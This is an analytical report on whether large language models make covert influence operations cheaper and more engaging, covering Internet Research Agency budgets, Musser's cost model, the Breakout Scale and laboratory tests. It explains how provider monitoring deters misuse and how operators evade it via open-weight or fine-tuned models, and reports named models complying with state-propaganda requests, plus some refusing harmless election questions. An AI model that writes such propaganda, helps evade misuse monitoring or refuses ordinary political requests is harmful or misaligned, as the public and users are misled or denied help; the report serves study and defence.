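# Do large language models make influence operations cheaper, and do they win more engagement?

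## How influence operations work and how their cost and effect are measured

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions or behaviour of a target audience. Governments, political parties, state media and marketing firms working for paying clients run them against foreign publics or their own. Much of the work takes place on social media through persona accounts, which present an invented person as real. The message may well be true. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines these operations by concealment, regardless of whether the content is accurate or who sends it. A state broadcaster that argues its government's case under its own name is therefore not running an influence operation, but it would be if it posted the same argument while posing as a voter in Ohio.

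Some people who run influence operations try to change minds. Others try to stir up people who already agree, or to draw attention away from an awkward story, which can work even if nobody believes the content.

Large language models (LLMs) are trained on text and can write, translate and rewrite it on request. Goldstein and colleagues forecast in 2023 that LLMs would cut the cost of producing propaganda and bring in new operators. The possible saving depends on how much of an operation's work is writing. The division of labour in one large operation is on public record.

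### What the work consists of

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as American activists online before and after the 2016 US presidential election. The US Department of Justice described how it worked in a February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*. The indictment's claims are allegations, though it quotes at length from the company's internal papers.

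The first step was to choose the message. Staff tracked American political groups on social media, noting each group's size, how often it posted and how many comments its posts drew. Two employees toured the United States for about three weeks in June 2014 to gather material. Managers then circulated themes. In an outline from February 2016, they told staff to criticise Hillary Clinton and the other candidates, except Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump.

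Employees called specialists wrote the posts and maintained the accounts. They worked day and night shifts that matched American time zones and had a list of US holidays. One employee posted, monitored and updated content for several American personas, so specialists can't all be counted as full-time writers. The company had hundreds of social media accounts and hundreds of email accounts under false names, and its IT department bought the infrastructure that hid the operators' location.

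The company then had to get people to see its posts. From 2015 it bought advertisements for its pages, and in 2016 it asked the administrators of large political groups to publicise its rallies. It also built its own followings, including more than 100,000 followers for a Twitter account that posed as the Tennessee Republican Party.

Managing the operation also took labour. Reviewers checked whether posts looked authentic and sent back corrections, and in September 2016 one reviewer reprimanded the specialist behind a Facebook group for publishing too little criticism of Clinton. The company had departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation and finance. Staff compiled reports on audience size, likes, comments and reposts. The company answered to Concord, Yevgeny Prigozhin's business group, which paid for the work.

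Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, similarly split operations into phases so that investigative teams can detect and disrupt them sooner.

Of these tasks, only drafting posts, comments and persona biographies is writing in the ordinary sense. An LLM can also help with some of the other work, which includes choosing themes, buying adverts, maintaining accounts and supervising staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's model Claude, describes operators who had the model draft employment contracts and rubrics for scoring staff, and who used it to build software for managing fake accounts. An estimate of savings based only on the price of a post would leave out these uses.

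### What the human version cost

According to the indictment, the Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people, and by July 2016 more than eighty of them worked on the "translator project", the department aimed at the United States. In September 2016 the monthly budget for Project Lakhta, a wider programme that also targeted audiences inside Russia and in other countries, exceeded 73 million rubles, or $1.25 million, including about one million rubles in bonuses. Because this budget also covered staff outside the translator project, dividing it by eighty employees, which gives more than $15,000 each per month, does not give a meaningful cost per person.

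The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* (2018), a criminal complaint against Project Lakhta's chief accountant, draws on her itemised books. Actual spending in 2016 came to about 720 million rubles, roughly $12 million. Expenses included office rent, garbage disposal, domain names, servers, social media adverts, posts bought for social networks, and payments for "activists" and bloggers.

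The complaint lists amounts for a few of these items for January to June 2018: over $60,000 for Facebook adverts, over $6,000 for Instagram adverts, and over $18,000 for bloggers and for "developing accounts" on Twitter. Together these make up less than 1 per cent of the proposed budget for those six months, which was more than $10 million. Wages and overheads presumably took most of the rest. Neither court document splits the payroll by task, so the cost of the writing is unknown.

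The share of an operation's spending that goes to writing limits how much a language model can save by making text cheaper. If writing takes up a share *w* of total spending and a model cuts the writing bill by a fraction *s*, total spending falls by *w* × *s*. As a hypothetical example, if writing is 30 per cent of spending and a model cuts the writing bill by 80 per cent, the operation saves 24 per cent of its total spending. If writing is only 10 per cent of spending, the saving drops to 8 per cent. Even if text were free, the remaining 1 − *w* would stay the same unless the model also took over some of the other work.

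### From a cheaper post to a changed mind

Cheaper writing affects an audience only through several further steps. Lower costs let an operation publish more posts, more posts may reach more people, some of those people react, and a few may change their minds. Each step has its own measure, and it is easy to mistake one measure for another.

Volume is the number of posts. Reach is the number of people or accounts to whom a platform showed a post, and platforms usually report it as views. Each display counts as a view, so one person who scrolls past ten posts adds ten views without necessarily reading any of them. Engagement means recorded reactions such as likes, replies, reposts and clicks. Authentic engagement comes from real people outside the operation rather than from its own or purchased accounts. Persuasion is a change in belief or attitude. Platforms' counters don't record it, so researchers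 have to ask people about their beliefs and attitudes, preferably before and after they see the material and with a comparison group that never saw it.

An operator that spends less on writing will not necessarily publish more. It may keep the money or spend it on adverts, and extra posts still need accounts to publish them and people to check them.

Posting more does not necessarily increase reach either. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, matched a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users with the contents of their feeds during the 2016 campaign. One per cent of the Russian accounts supplied 89 per cent of the Russian posts in those feeds, so doubling the output of the other accounts would have raised the total by only about 11 per cent. By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of exposure to foreign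 operations' posts came from retweets by ordinary accounts that users followed. One per cent of users received 70 per cent of the exposures to Russian posts. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed held about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Engagement counts are much smaller than view counts. Eady and colleagues cite Twitter's count of 288 million views of the Russian accounts' posts between September and mid-November 2016, and a count of 1.4 million likes, retweets, replies and other direct interactions. If both figures cover the same posts, that is about one reaction for every 200 views. A set of Facebook adverts for the agency's Florida rallies in August 2016 seems to have done far better. According to the US Department of Justice, it reached over 59,000 users, of whom over 8,300 clicked, or about one in seven. The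 two rates are hardly comparable, because the Twitter rate is reactions per view to posts from a whole network of accounts, while the Facebook rate is the share of users who clicked on paid adverts in a single state. People wrote the material in both cases, so a difference in engagement need not reflect a difference in authorship.

Engagement can also be fake. Anthropic describes a commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters that ran about a thousand fake X accounts and let its users set the number of artificial views for each target. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboards showed millions of likes and views for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify these figures because they came from the operator's own tools. Operators' reports to clients therefore deserve suspicion. Goldstein and colleagues note that intelligence agencies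 have also inflated the impact of their operations for bureaucratic gain.

Even a genuine like may come from somebody who already agreed. In the Twitter study, users who identified as strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, and they needed the least persuading to vote for Trump. Eady and colleagues compared each respondent's views before the campaign with their views just before the election, and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Their central estimate for the vote was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards him. This is the best evidence from that campaign that an operation can reach many people with very little effect on their views or votes. However, the study is observational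 and covers only posts on Twitter, and it counts users as exposed if a post was in their feed, whether or not they noticed it.

An operation can have an effect without completing every step. A post may sway a reader who never clicks on anything, and an operation meant to distract could succeed without changing opinions. Goldstein and colleagues call clicks and shares inadequate proxies for influence, and these counts can overstate or understate it.

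### The Breakout Scale

Because persuasion is hard to observe, investigators often rate how far an operation spread. They usually use a six-category scale that the researcher Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020). The scale considers which platforms carried the content, which communities picked it up, and who repeated it, all of which an outsider can check when the operation is discovered.

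| Category | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform | Posts posing as grassroots praise for Kenya's energy minister, which circulated among fake accounts and local influencers |
| Two | It spreads in one community across several platforms, or across several communities on one platform | About 70 fake news sites and matching X accounts run by a French advertising agency |
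| Three | It spreads on several platforms and reaches several communities | Invented Bengali news videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | Pro-Russian stories that a radio station in Bangui broadcast daily and local news outlets carried |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for office repeats an operation's invented story to supporters |
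| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | A protest and counter-protest in Houston in 2016 that the Internet Research Agency organised through Facebook |

The examples for Categories One to Four are operations that used Claude and that Anthropic itself rated. The Category Five example is hypothetical, and the Category Six example applies Nimmo's definition to an event that Goldstein and colleagues recount.

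A category on the Breakout Scale rates how far an operation has spread, not whether it changed minds. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents this as the point of the scale, because analysts don't have to measure changes in the targets' behaviour. The categories don't measure audience size either. A call for violence puts an operation in Category Six however few people read it, and a radio station with a small audience may be enough for Category Four.

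Raters also have some latitude. Anthropic put the Bengali videos in Category Three because they appeared on several platforms and channels, but it reported no evidence that they had reached an audience beyond those channels. Nimmo's definition requires several communities as well as several platforms, so a stricter rater might have chosen Category Two.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a different complaint, that the scale assumes operators want to go viral. It argues that the scale works less well for operations that never needed wide exposure, such as those where personas build relationships inside a community. These private conversations could matter a good deal to the people in them and still rate as Category One. The objection seems right, but the scale is still usable for mass posting, which makes up most of the documented cases.

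### Two questions that evidence could answer

The saving from an LLM is how much less an operator spends with it than with human writers to publish the same number of posts of the same quality, including the cost of checking drafts and all non-writing work. Direct evidence would be an operator's budgets, staff numbers and output from before and after it adopted an LLM. The price of a thousand machine-written words is not direct evidence on its own, because it leaves out those other costs.

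LLMs win more engagement if their posts draw more authentic engagement per view than posts by people, when the accounts, topic, timing and advertising money are the same. Testing this requires a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what would have happened if people had written the same campaign. Engagement with the LLM's posts alone can't provide that estimate, whether they get thousands of likes or none. A person posting from the same obscure account might also have got none.

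## What cost models predict

In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI gave three reasons why LLMs would lower the cost of influence operations. Drawing on a workshop with 30 specialists in disinformation and machine learning, the group argued that LLMs would write the posts, reduce the work of inventing personas, and produce text that fits the target's culture closely enough to avoid the mistakes that give foreign operators away. As costs fell, more people and organisations would find an operation worth trying, and firms that sell propaganda could win business by automating the writing. The group was highly confident that propagandists would find LLMs useful, but left open how they would use them.

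In the calculation that came with the forecast, someone has to read the LLM's drafts and discard the bad ones, so the LLM saves money only if finding a usable draft takes less time than writing a post. If one draft in five is usable, the operator breaks even when a reviewer can read five drafts in the time it takes to write one post.

Micah Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) compares the cost of writing short social media posts by hand with the cost of having an LLM draft them and a person approve them. It covers only the cost of producing text, not accounts, adverts or an operation's other expenses.

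### The cost of a usable post

In Musser's notation *w* is the hourly wage (not the share of spending that goes to writing, as in the previous section) and *L* is the number of posts a person writes in an hour. A post written by hand therefore costs

*w* / *L*

At $5.47 an hour and 15 posts an hour, the midpoints of Musser's ranges, that is about 36 cents.

With an LLM, the same person reviews drafts instead of writing them. In Musser's model, this is α times as fast as writing, counting the time spent instructing the LLM. The reviewer gets through α*L* drafts an hour, so each draft costs *w* / (α*L*) in wages. Running the LLM once to generate the draft costs a further *IC* (for "inference cost").

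Only some drafts are good enough to post. If *p* is the usable output rate, the share of drafts that an operator would post, perhaps after a light edit, then it takes 1/*p* drafts on average to get one post. The cost of a usable post is

(*w* / (α*L*) + *IC*) / *p*

The LLM breaks even when this equals *w* / *L*. Solving for *p* gives the break-even usable output rate:

*p*\* = 1/α + *IC* × *L* / *w*

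The first term is the time needed to review a draft as a fraction of the time needed to write a post. The second is the cost of a draft as a fraction of the cost of a handwritten post. With α at 6 and *IC* at one cent, again the midpoints, the terms are 0.167 and 0.027, so the operator breaks even when about 19 per cent of the LLM's drafts are usable. Above that point, the operator saves a fraction 1 − *p*\*/*p* of the cost of writing the posts by hand.

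Musser points out that a reviewer who takes time to fix weak drafts will use more of them, which raises *p*, but will get through fewer in an hour, which lowers α.

### Where the numbers come from

| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | Russian job adverts and press reports |
| *L* | Posts written per hour | 5 to 25 | Press reports on Russian quotas |
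| α | Speed of reviewing relative to writing | 2 to 10 | Studies of programmers using AI |
| *IC* | Price of one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | LLM prices in 2023 |
| *P* | Cost of getting back in after a ban | Half an hour to two hours of wages | Musser's assumption |

The highest wages come from Internet Research Agency job adverts of 2014 and 2015, and the lowest from Cyber Front Z, a pro-Russian group where a reporter for the St Petersburg outlet Fontanka successfully interviewed for a job in 2022. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments per shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while the Internet Research Agency's Twitter staff had to write five or six tweets an hour in 2014.

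Nobody had timed people reviewing propaganda drafts, so Musser took the review speed, α, from studies of programmers who accept or reject an AI's suggested code. Applying the same speeds to tweets is a guess. A tweet takes seconds to read, but a reviewer also has to judge whether it suits the persona, which may take longer than spotting a bad line of code.

The price of a draft assumes posts of about 40 tokens, the short pieces of text that companies count when billing for LLM use. Musser multiplied the highest 2023 price by ten to allow for operators who run an LLM less efficiently on their own hardware.

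There is no range for *p*, because it depends on the LLM and the task. Musser varies it freely and works out the result at each value.

### What the model predicts

Musser calculated the result for 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges. On average, the LLM broke even when 25 per cent of its output was usable, and 95 per cent of the break-even rates fell between 12 and 51 per cent. An LLM with half its drafts usable was cheaper than people alone in nearly every case, according to Musser's plain-language summary, CSET's *How much money could large language models save propagandists*.

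Averaged over Musser's ranges, the formula's reviewing term is about 0.20 and its price term about 0.04, which together give roughly the 25 per cent threshold. Reviewing speed accounts for most of the threshold and, in Musser's sensitivity analysis, for the vast majority of the uncertainty. Wages hardly affect the break-even point, because the same person earns the same wage for writing or reviewing.

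If 75 per cent of drafts are usable, the cost of producing text falls by just over two thirds. An operator would save about $3 million on ten million posts that would cost about $4.4 million to write by hand. Musser puts the largest saving at up to 70 per cent, for a highly reliable LLM. Better LLMs can raise this saving only so far while people still check every draft, because even if every draft were free and usable, a reviewer who works six times as fast as a writer would still cost a sixth as much.

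The percentage is more trustworthy than the dollar amount, which has a 95 per cent interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. That spread comes largely from wages and writing speed, which Musser sampled independently even though, in the sources, low pay goes with high quotas. Cyber Front Z's pay and quota work out at 6 to 14 cents a comment. For the Internet Research Agency in 2014, Musser's estimate of wages and the reported quota give 58 cents to $1.09 a tweet. The average of 44 cents falls between these two ranges and matches neither operation. Ten million comments at Cyber Front Z's rates would cost at most $1.4 million to write by hand, so no LLM could save $3 million on them.

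Dropping the human reviewer raises the saving to about 97 per cent in Musser's calculation, because a fully automated post costs about one cent and one written by a person costs 44 cents. Musser thought few operators would risk this with the LLMs of 2023, except in campaigns meant to distract, where the quality of each post matters little. That judgement is now the most dated part of the analysis. An operator who trusts a second LLM to screen the first one's drafts no longer pays people to review them, so the 70 per cent limit on savings no longer applies.

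### Monitoring and open-weight models

A company that runs an LLM on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts. Musser represents this with λ, the chance that the company catches the operator on any one draft, and *P*, the cost of getting back in. On average, monitoring adds λ*P* to the cost of each draft, so a usable post costs

(*w* / (α*L*) + *IC* + λ*P*) / *p*

The average value of *P* is $6.84, so a 1 per cent chance of detection per draft adds about 7 cents to a draft that otherwise costs about 10 cents.

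Monitoring can in principle deter operators from using an LLM if their only alternative is to write by hand. When 75 per cent of drafts are usable, this requires a detection chance of about 4 per cent per draft (95 per cent interval: 0.9 to 12 per cent). Below 0.1 per cent, monitoring makes almost no difference. A 10 per cent chance would remove the incentive to use an LLM in nearly all of Musser's samples, but CSET describes that level of detection as extremely hard to achieve.

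Open-weight models weaken this deterrent because the developer cannot monitor a model that someone has downloaded. The operator puts up with monitoring only while it costs less than switching to the open-weight model and throwing away more drafts. If the monitored LLM has a usable output rate of *p*₁ and the open-weight one *p*₂, the most that monitoring can add to the cost of a post is

(*w* / (α*L*) + *IC*) × (1/*p*₂ − 1/*p*₁)

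Musser finds that if the open-weight model is 90 per cent as reliable as the monitored one, and both produce usable drafts more than half the time, a detection chance of roughly 0.2 per cent is enough to make the operator switch to the open-weight model. Under the same assumptions, monitoring adds under $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts. Elsewhere the paper puts the added cost at $740,000 when the models' usable output rates are 75 and 70 per cent. That looks like an error, since a narrower gap between the models should lower the cost. Putting average values into the formula gives about $96,000.

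The gap has probably narrowed since 2023. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks LLM releases and prices, reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on a general ability index, against 58 for the leading model. Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights by early November. The index does not measure how well a model writes tweets, but short posts are easy to write, and small models may be good enough. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that small open-weight models suit covert operators because they run locally and without oversight.

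All of this assumes that operators choose the cheapest method, but some may use whatever is convenient. In *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, a summary of their report, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues expected propagandists to turn to open-weight models if companies restricted the best ones. Yet Musser notes that Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message in April 2023, which suggests that their operators were using a monitored service and not reading its output. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report also describes operators who used Claude even though the company could see what they were doing. Monitoring may therefore stop more operators than the cost model implies.

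### Whether a state should train its own

A government could avoid monitoring by training its own LLM. Musser assumed this would cost $4.6 million, the estimated cost of training OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3. The alternative was to fine-tune an existing open-weight model, adapting it to the task, for $600.

If all of the drafts from the state's own LLM were usable, compared with 85 per cent from the fine-tuned one, the state's own LLM would pay off only after about 410 million posts (95 per cent interval: 82 million to 1.1 billion). The threshold is this high because, at average values, going from 85 to 100 per cent saves less than two cents a post.

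Few operations come near that size. Musser estimated from Twitter's releases of data on covert campaigns that Serbia and Saudi Arabia each posted about 17 million tweets, the highest totals for the period from late 2018 to 2021. Those releases were incomplete, so the true totals were probably higher. China may be the exception, since the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that its government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. But the work is spread across many officials and offices, and no single one would recover the cost of training. A state would also fail to recover that cost if someone released a better open-weight model before the state had written enough posts. This would probably have happened, given how quickly these models have improved.

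Fine-tuning recovers its $600 cost after about 130,000 posts when the alternative is an equally reliable monitored LLM with a 0.1 per cent chance of detection.

### A campaign of 10,000 posts at 2026 prices

LLM prices have changed a lot since Musser's analysis. Suppose an operator needs 10,000 short posts and pays staff $6 an hour. Each worker can write 15 posts an hour by hand or review 90 LLM drafts, three quarters of which are usable. Each draft takes 500 tokens of instructions and 40 tokens of output. These assumptions are illustrative and close to Musser's midpoints.

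At the cheap end, OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna. At the expensive end, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 and $40, and Willison reports the same prices for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Many LLMs also generate "reasoning" text before they answer, which companies bill as output. The table shows the cost without reasoning and with 1,000 reasoning tokens per draft.

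| | People only | GPT-6 Luna and reviewers | Claude Fable 5.2 and reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts written or drafts reviewed | 10,000 | 13,333 | 13,333 |
| Hours of work | 667 | 148 | 148 |
| Wages | $4,000 | $889 | $889 |
| LLM fees without reasoning | none | $1 | $75 |
| LLM fees with reasoning | none | $8 | $608 |
| Total | $4,000 | $890 to $897 | $964 to $1,497 |
| Saving | none | 78% | 63% to 76% |

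With the cheap model, wages make up almost the whole bill. A low-cost model from the Chinese company DeepSeek would hardly change the total, because the drafts would cost about $2 without reasoning at the off-peak prices in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. They would have cost $133 at Musser's 2023 midpoint of one cent a draft, so the fall in prices since then has saved this operator only about $130 out of $4,000.

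Price still matters for an operator who uses a leading model with a lot of reasoning, because the share of outputs that must be usable to break even rises from 17 to 28 per cent. But the operator has little reason to pay that much for a tweet unless the better model saves a lot of reviewing.

The saving depends much more on how fast people review drafts and how many drafts are usable. With GPT-6 Luna, it drops from 78 to 33 per cent if reviewing is only twice as fast as writing, instead of six times. It also drops to 33 per cent if reviewing stays six times as fast but only a quarter of drafts are usable, instead of three quarters. If nobody reviews the drafts, 10,000 of them cost less than a dollar, but the operator would publish about 2,500 unusable posts, assuming three quarters of drafts are usable.

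Longer text is also cheap to generate. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard it is to verify false articles written by LLMs, found that the cheapest models cost about a tenth of a cent per article.

### What the saving does to the whole budget

If writing takes up 20 per cent of an operation's budget, cutting writing costs by 70 per cent saves 14 per cent of the total. At that rate, Project Lakhta, the wider Russian programme, would have saved about $175,000 of its September 2016 budget.

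Musser acknowledges that running a large network of accounts often costs more than producing its content. Opening the accounts costs little. A University of Cambridge index tracks what sellers charge for the text-message verification that a new fake account needs. The average price was 10 cents for X and Instagram and 8 cents for Facebook, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025). At those prices, verifying a thousand X accounts costs about $100, less than the reviewing in the example above. The larger costs presumably come later, when operators have to keep accounts from being banned, build followings and buy promotion.

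Small operators may save a larger share of their costs. Someone who works alone with a few free accounts may spend almost all their effort on writing, so a 70 per cent saving on writing would be close to a 70 per cent saving overall. The 14 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of whether new operators will appear.

### Whether writing or reach is the bottleneck

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown because cheaper posts matter little if nobody sees them. In their view, false stories were already cheap to make, easy to find and mostly ignored. They say more misinformation leads to more consumption only if supply was short or people wanted misinformation and could not find it, and they see no evidence of either.

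They point to research showing that the average internet user sees very little misinformation, while a small group of very active users consumes most of it. Members of this group are strongly partisan or have little trust in institutions, and they had no trouble finding material before LLMs existed. The details of a false story also matter less to them than the broad narrative it supports, so a few stories can satisfy them as well as a thousand. Since people's attention is limited, extra posts mostly compete with each other. On this view, the cost of reaching people is the main constraint, and LLMs do not change the systems that distribute posts.

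The same argument applies if LLMs make misinformation better written. Journalists can use LLMs too, and reliable news is so much more common than misinformation that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to overtake it.

Two of the three authors, Simon and Altay, returned to the question after the 2024 elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they concluded that the large effects many had predicted did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more than AI. They made the same case in a shorter piece for the Reuters Institute, *Generative AI and elections*. These findings count against the most alarming forecasts, but they concern the effect on elections, and an operator could have saved a great deal of money in 2024 without changing any result.

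The demand argument is strong for websites that publish invented news, because readers have to want such stories enough to click on them. It is weaker for persona accounts, because a fake voter who comments under a popular politician's post can reach readers who weren't looking for the comment. Such comments may be meant to make an opinion look common, which requires many that do not look copied. Before LLMs, operators often pasted the same text across many accounts, which made the networks easier to detect. The supply of original text therefore limited these operations, though their comments still had to compete for attention.

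Goldstein and colleagues give two early examples in which one person did what would once have taken a team. A researcher fine-tuned a freely available model on posts from the message board 4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. In 2019 a medical student at Harvard submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. Neither case involved paying for reach, because anyone can post on 4chan and a public consultation invites comments from strangers. Cheap writing matters most in places like these, where access is free and the only real cost is producing the text.

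Russian military intelligence ran a news site about Syria under invented journalists' names, and it came to light after articles under one name began copying those under another. People linked to the Internet Research Agency later hired real freelancers to write for their fake outlets, and some of the freelancers investigated their employer and exposed it. With an LLM, both operations could have produced articles in fluent English without plagiarising or hiring freelancers who might expose them.

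Musser's formula understates this advantage because it uses the same wage for writers and reviewers. Suppose a fluent writer costs $20 an hour, a reviewer costs $6, and reviewing is six times as fast as writing. Ignoring the small cost of generating the drafts, the share that must be usable to break even falls from 17 per cent to 5 per cent. But a cheap reviewer who doesn't know the language well will miss mistakes that a native speaker would notice at once. An operator who could never have hired fluent writers may still accept some mistakes, since otherwise there would have been no campaign in that language.

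Cheap text can also burden fact-checkers, because checking an article can cost far more than writing it. In *VEX-Bench*, checking an article with AI cost more than 20 cents, mostly for web searches, while writing it had cost a tenth of a cent. But fact-checkers can ignore the many articles that nobody reads, so the burden also depends on reach.

For large operations that publish through their own accounts, the sceptics have the better argument. Most of the Russian Twitter accounts that Eady and colleagues studied would have gained little exposure by writing more. Volume is also a poor guide to harm. *Small models, big threats* (2026), which estimates the computing power needed for campaigns of different sizes, notes that it is hard to predict how much damage 1,000 tweets would do compared with a million.

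The sceptics' evidence is weaker for small operators and for languages that foreign propagandists used to write badly. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that they rely mostly on data from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere. If reach is the main constraint everywhere, operators who adopt LLMs should publish more without gaining much of an audience. If difficulty with writing was holding some operators back, small operations and campaigns in languages their operators don't speak should both become more common.

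## Laboratory tests and simulations of automated persona accounts

Musser's cost model did not determine what share of an LLM's drafts an operator could post. Laboratory tests measure factors that affect this share, such as whether LLMs will write propaganda when asked and how often readers mistake the result for human writing, but they do not measure the share directly. Some researchers have also run networks of LLM-controlled accounts on simulated platforms. None of the output from these tests and simulations reaches a real audience.

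### Whether LLMs agree to write the posts

Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, tested 13 LLMs released between 2019 and 2024. They sent each one 2,200 requests for news articles, account biographies, posts and replies that an operation aimed at British voters could use. Half of the requests were for a campaign spreading false information about how to vote, and half were for a campaign spreading invented stories about members of parliament. The researchers did not try to get around the LLMs' safety training.

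Most of the LLMs complied. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro openly refused more than 10 per cent of the requests in either half. The five oldest LLMs produced 84 per cent of the answers that made no sense or avoided the task without openly refusing.

Llama 2 and Gemma also refused to answer harmless questions about elections, and all three LLMs that refused requests did so more often when asked to write as a right-wing voter than as a left-wing one. Much of the requested text looked harmless, since a fake voter's biography reads much like a real one's. Williams and colleagues do not argue that LLMs should refuse all such requests.

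Those LLMs are now several generations old. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer ones in July 2026, using claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. It counted an LLM as complying if its post repeated the claim without weakening it or made it more harmful. As a control, it asked for posts about harmless political facts. The table shows seven of the 17.

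| LLM | Complied with state-linked claims | Made the claim more harmful | Complied with harmless claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 1% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 1% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45% | 0% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 17% | 96% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78% | 10% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 62% | 96% |

An LLM can have low compliance for reasons other than detecting propaganda. Claude Haiku 4.5 was cautious about political posts in general. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is not in the table, complied with 96 per cent of the harmless claims but only 18 per cent of well-documented claims critical of China, which looks like censorship. Newer LLMs are not always stricter either. Claude Opus 5 complied more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which complied about 3 per cent of the time.

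An operator needs only one LLM that complies, so the most compliant models, in the bottom rows of the table, matter more than the average. The last two, Gemma and Ministral, are open-weight models that operators can also use without being monitored. All the requests were in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect higher compliance in other languages.

These percentages don't show how much of the output an operator could use. The Ministral models made up details in more than 60 per cent of their answers, and an operator with a fixed message might have to discard many of those. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but toned down the claim in 35 per cent of cases. A reviewer can discard a refusal at a glance, but Musser's formula assumes that every draft takes the same time to review, so it would overstate the cost of using an LLM that often refuses.

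Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports tests of the company's own models in simulated conversations that follow the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94 per cent of the conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 90 per cent. These rates are broadly in line with Quelle and colleagues' results for other Claude models, although the two tests used different requests.

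### Whether readers take the output for human writing

Williams and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,340 people in Britain. Each participant saw a set of texts, half written by a single LLM and half by a separate team of researchers, and marked each one as human or AI.

For nine of the 13 LLMs, participants on average mistook more than half of the output for human writing. The figure was 62 per cent for Llama 3 and 59 per cent for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and participants labelled the output of both as human more often than the human-written items shown beside it. Newer LLMs generally did better. The LLMs did worst with false news about a local election date, which Londoners judged. Across all 13 LLMs, participants marked 44 per cent of this material as human, compared with 48 to 53 per cent of the stories about a politician. Mistakes in local detail have tended to expose foreign operations,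 and LLMs had not fully solved that problem by 2024.

An LLM would reach about the 50 per cent mark even if participants guessed at random, since half of the items were written by humans. Participants also seem to have expected an even split. The more often they took an LLM's text for human, the more often they mistook the researchers' text for AI. The two scores that beat human writing may partly reflect this expectation. Still, the results show that participants could not reliably tell LLM text from human text, which is probably all that an operator needs.

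The survey participants knew that some of the text came from an AI, and they were asked to judge every item. People scrolling through a feed get no such warning, so they are probably easier to fool, but they may not read the post at all. A post that passes as human can still go unnoticed, as many human posts do. The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether the writing would expose an operation, but not about engagement.

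The experiments also suggest that a network of accounts may be easier to detect when its posts resemble each other. Participants saw 15 items of each kind from the same LLM, and in two of the three experiments they were better at spotting items that resembled the rest. An investigator who collects a whole network's posts would have that clue, unlike an ordinary user who sees only one.

### Whether small models can hold a persona

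A persona account has to sound like the same person from one post to the next. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London tested whether four models small enough to run on consumer hardware could do this. Each model wrote as eight personas that differed in ideology, tone and style. In each of 180 discussions from a Reddit debating forum, every persona replied once to the original post and once to a counter-argument. The models wrote all 11,520 replies without refusing.

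Another model scored every reply from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the persona's style, tone and political stance. Average scores differed little between the four models, ranging from 3.9 to 4.4, and the choice of persona mattered more. Replies from a sarcastic right-wing persona and a condescending moderate one scored about half a point lower when the scoring model was also given the discussion they were replying to.

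The personas became more extreme in arguments. Among the far-left and far-right personas, the judge rated 42 to 64 per cent of replies to the original post as extreme, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 85 per cent of replies to a counter-argument. The models were also poor at keeping to the target length of 300 characters. Only 3 to 25 per cent of replies to the original post came within a fifth of it, so an operator might have to trim many of them.

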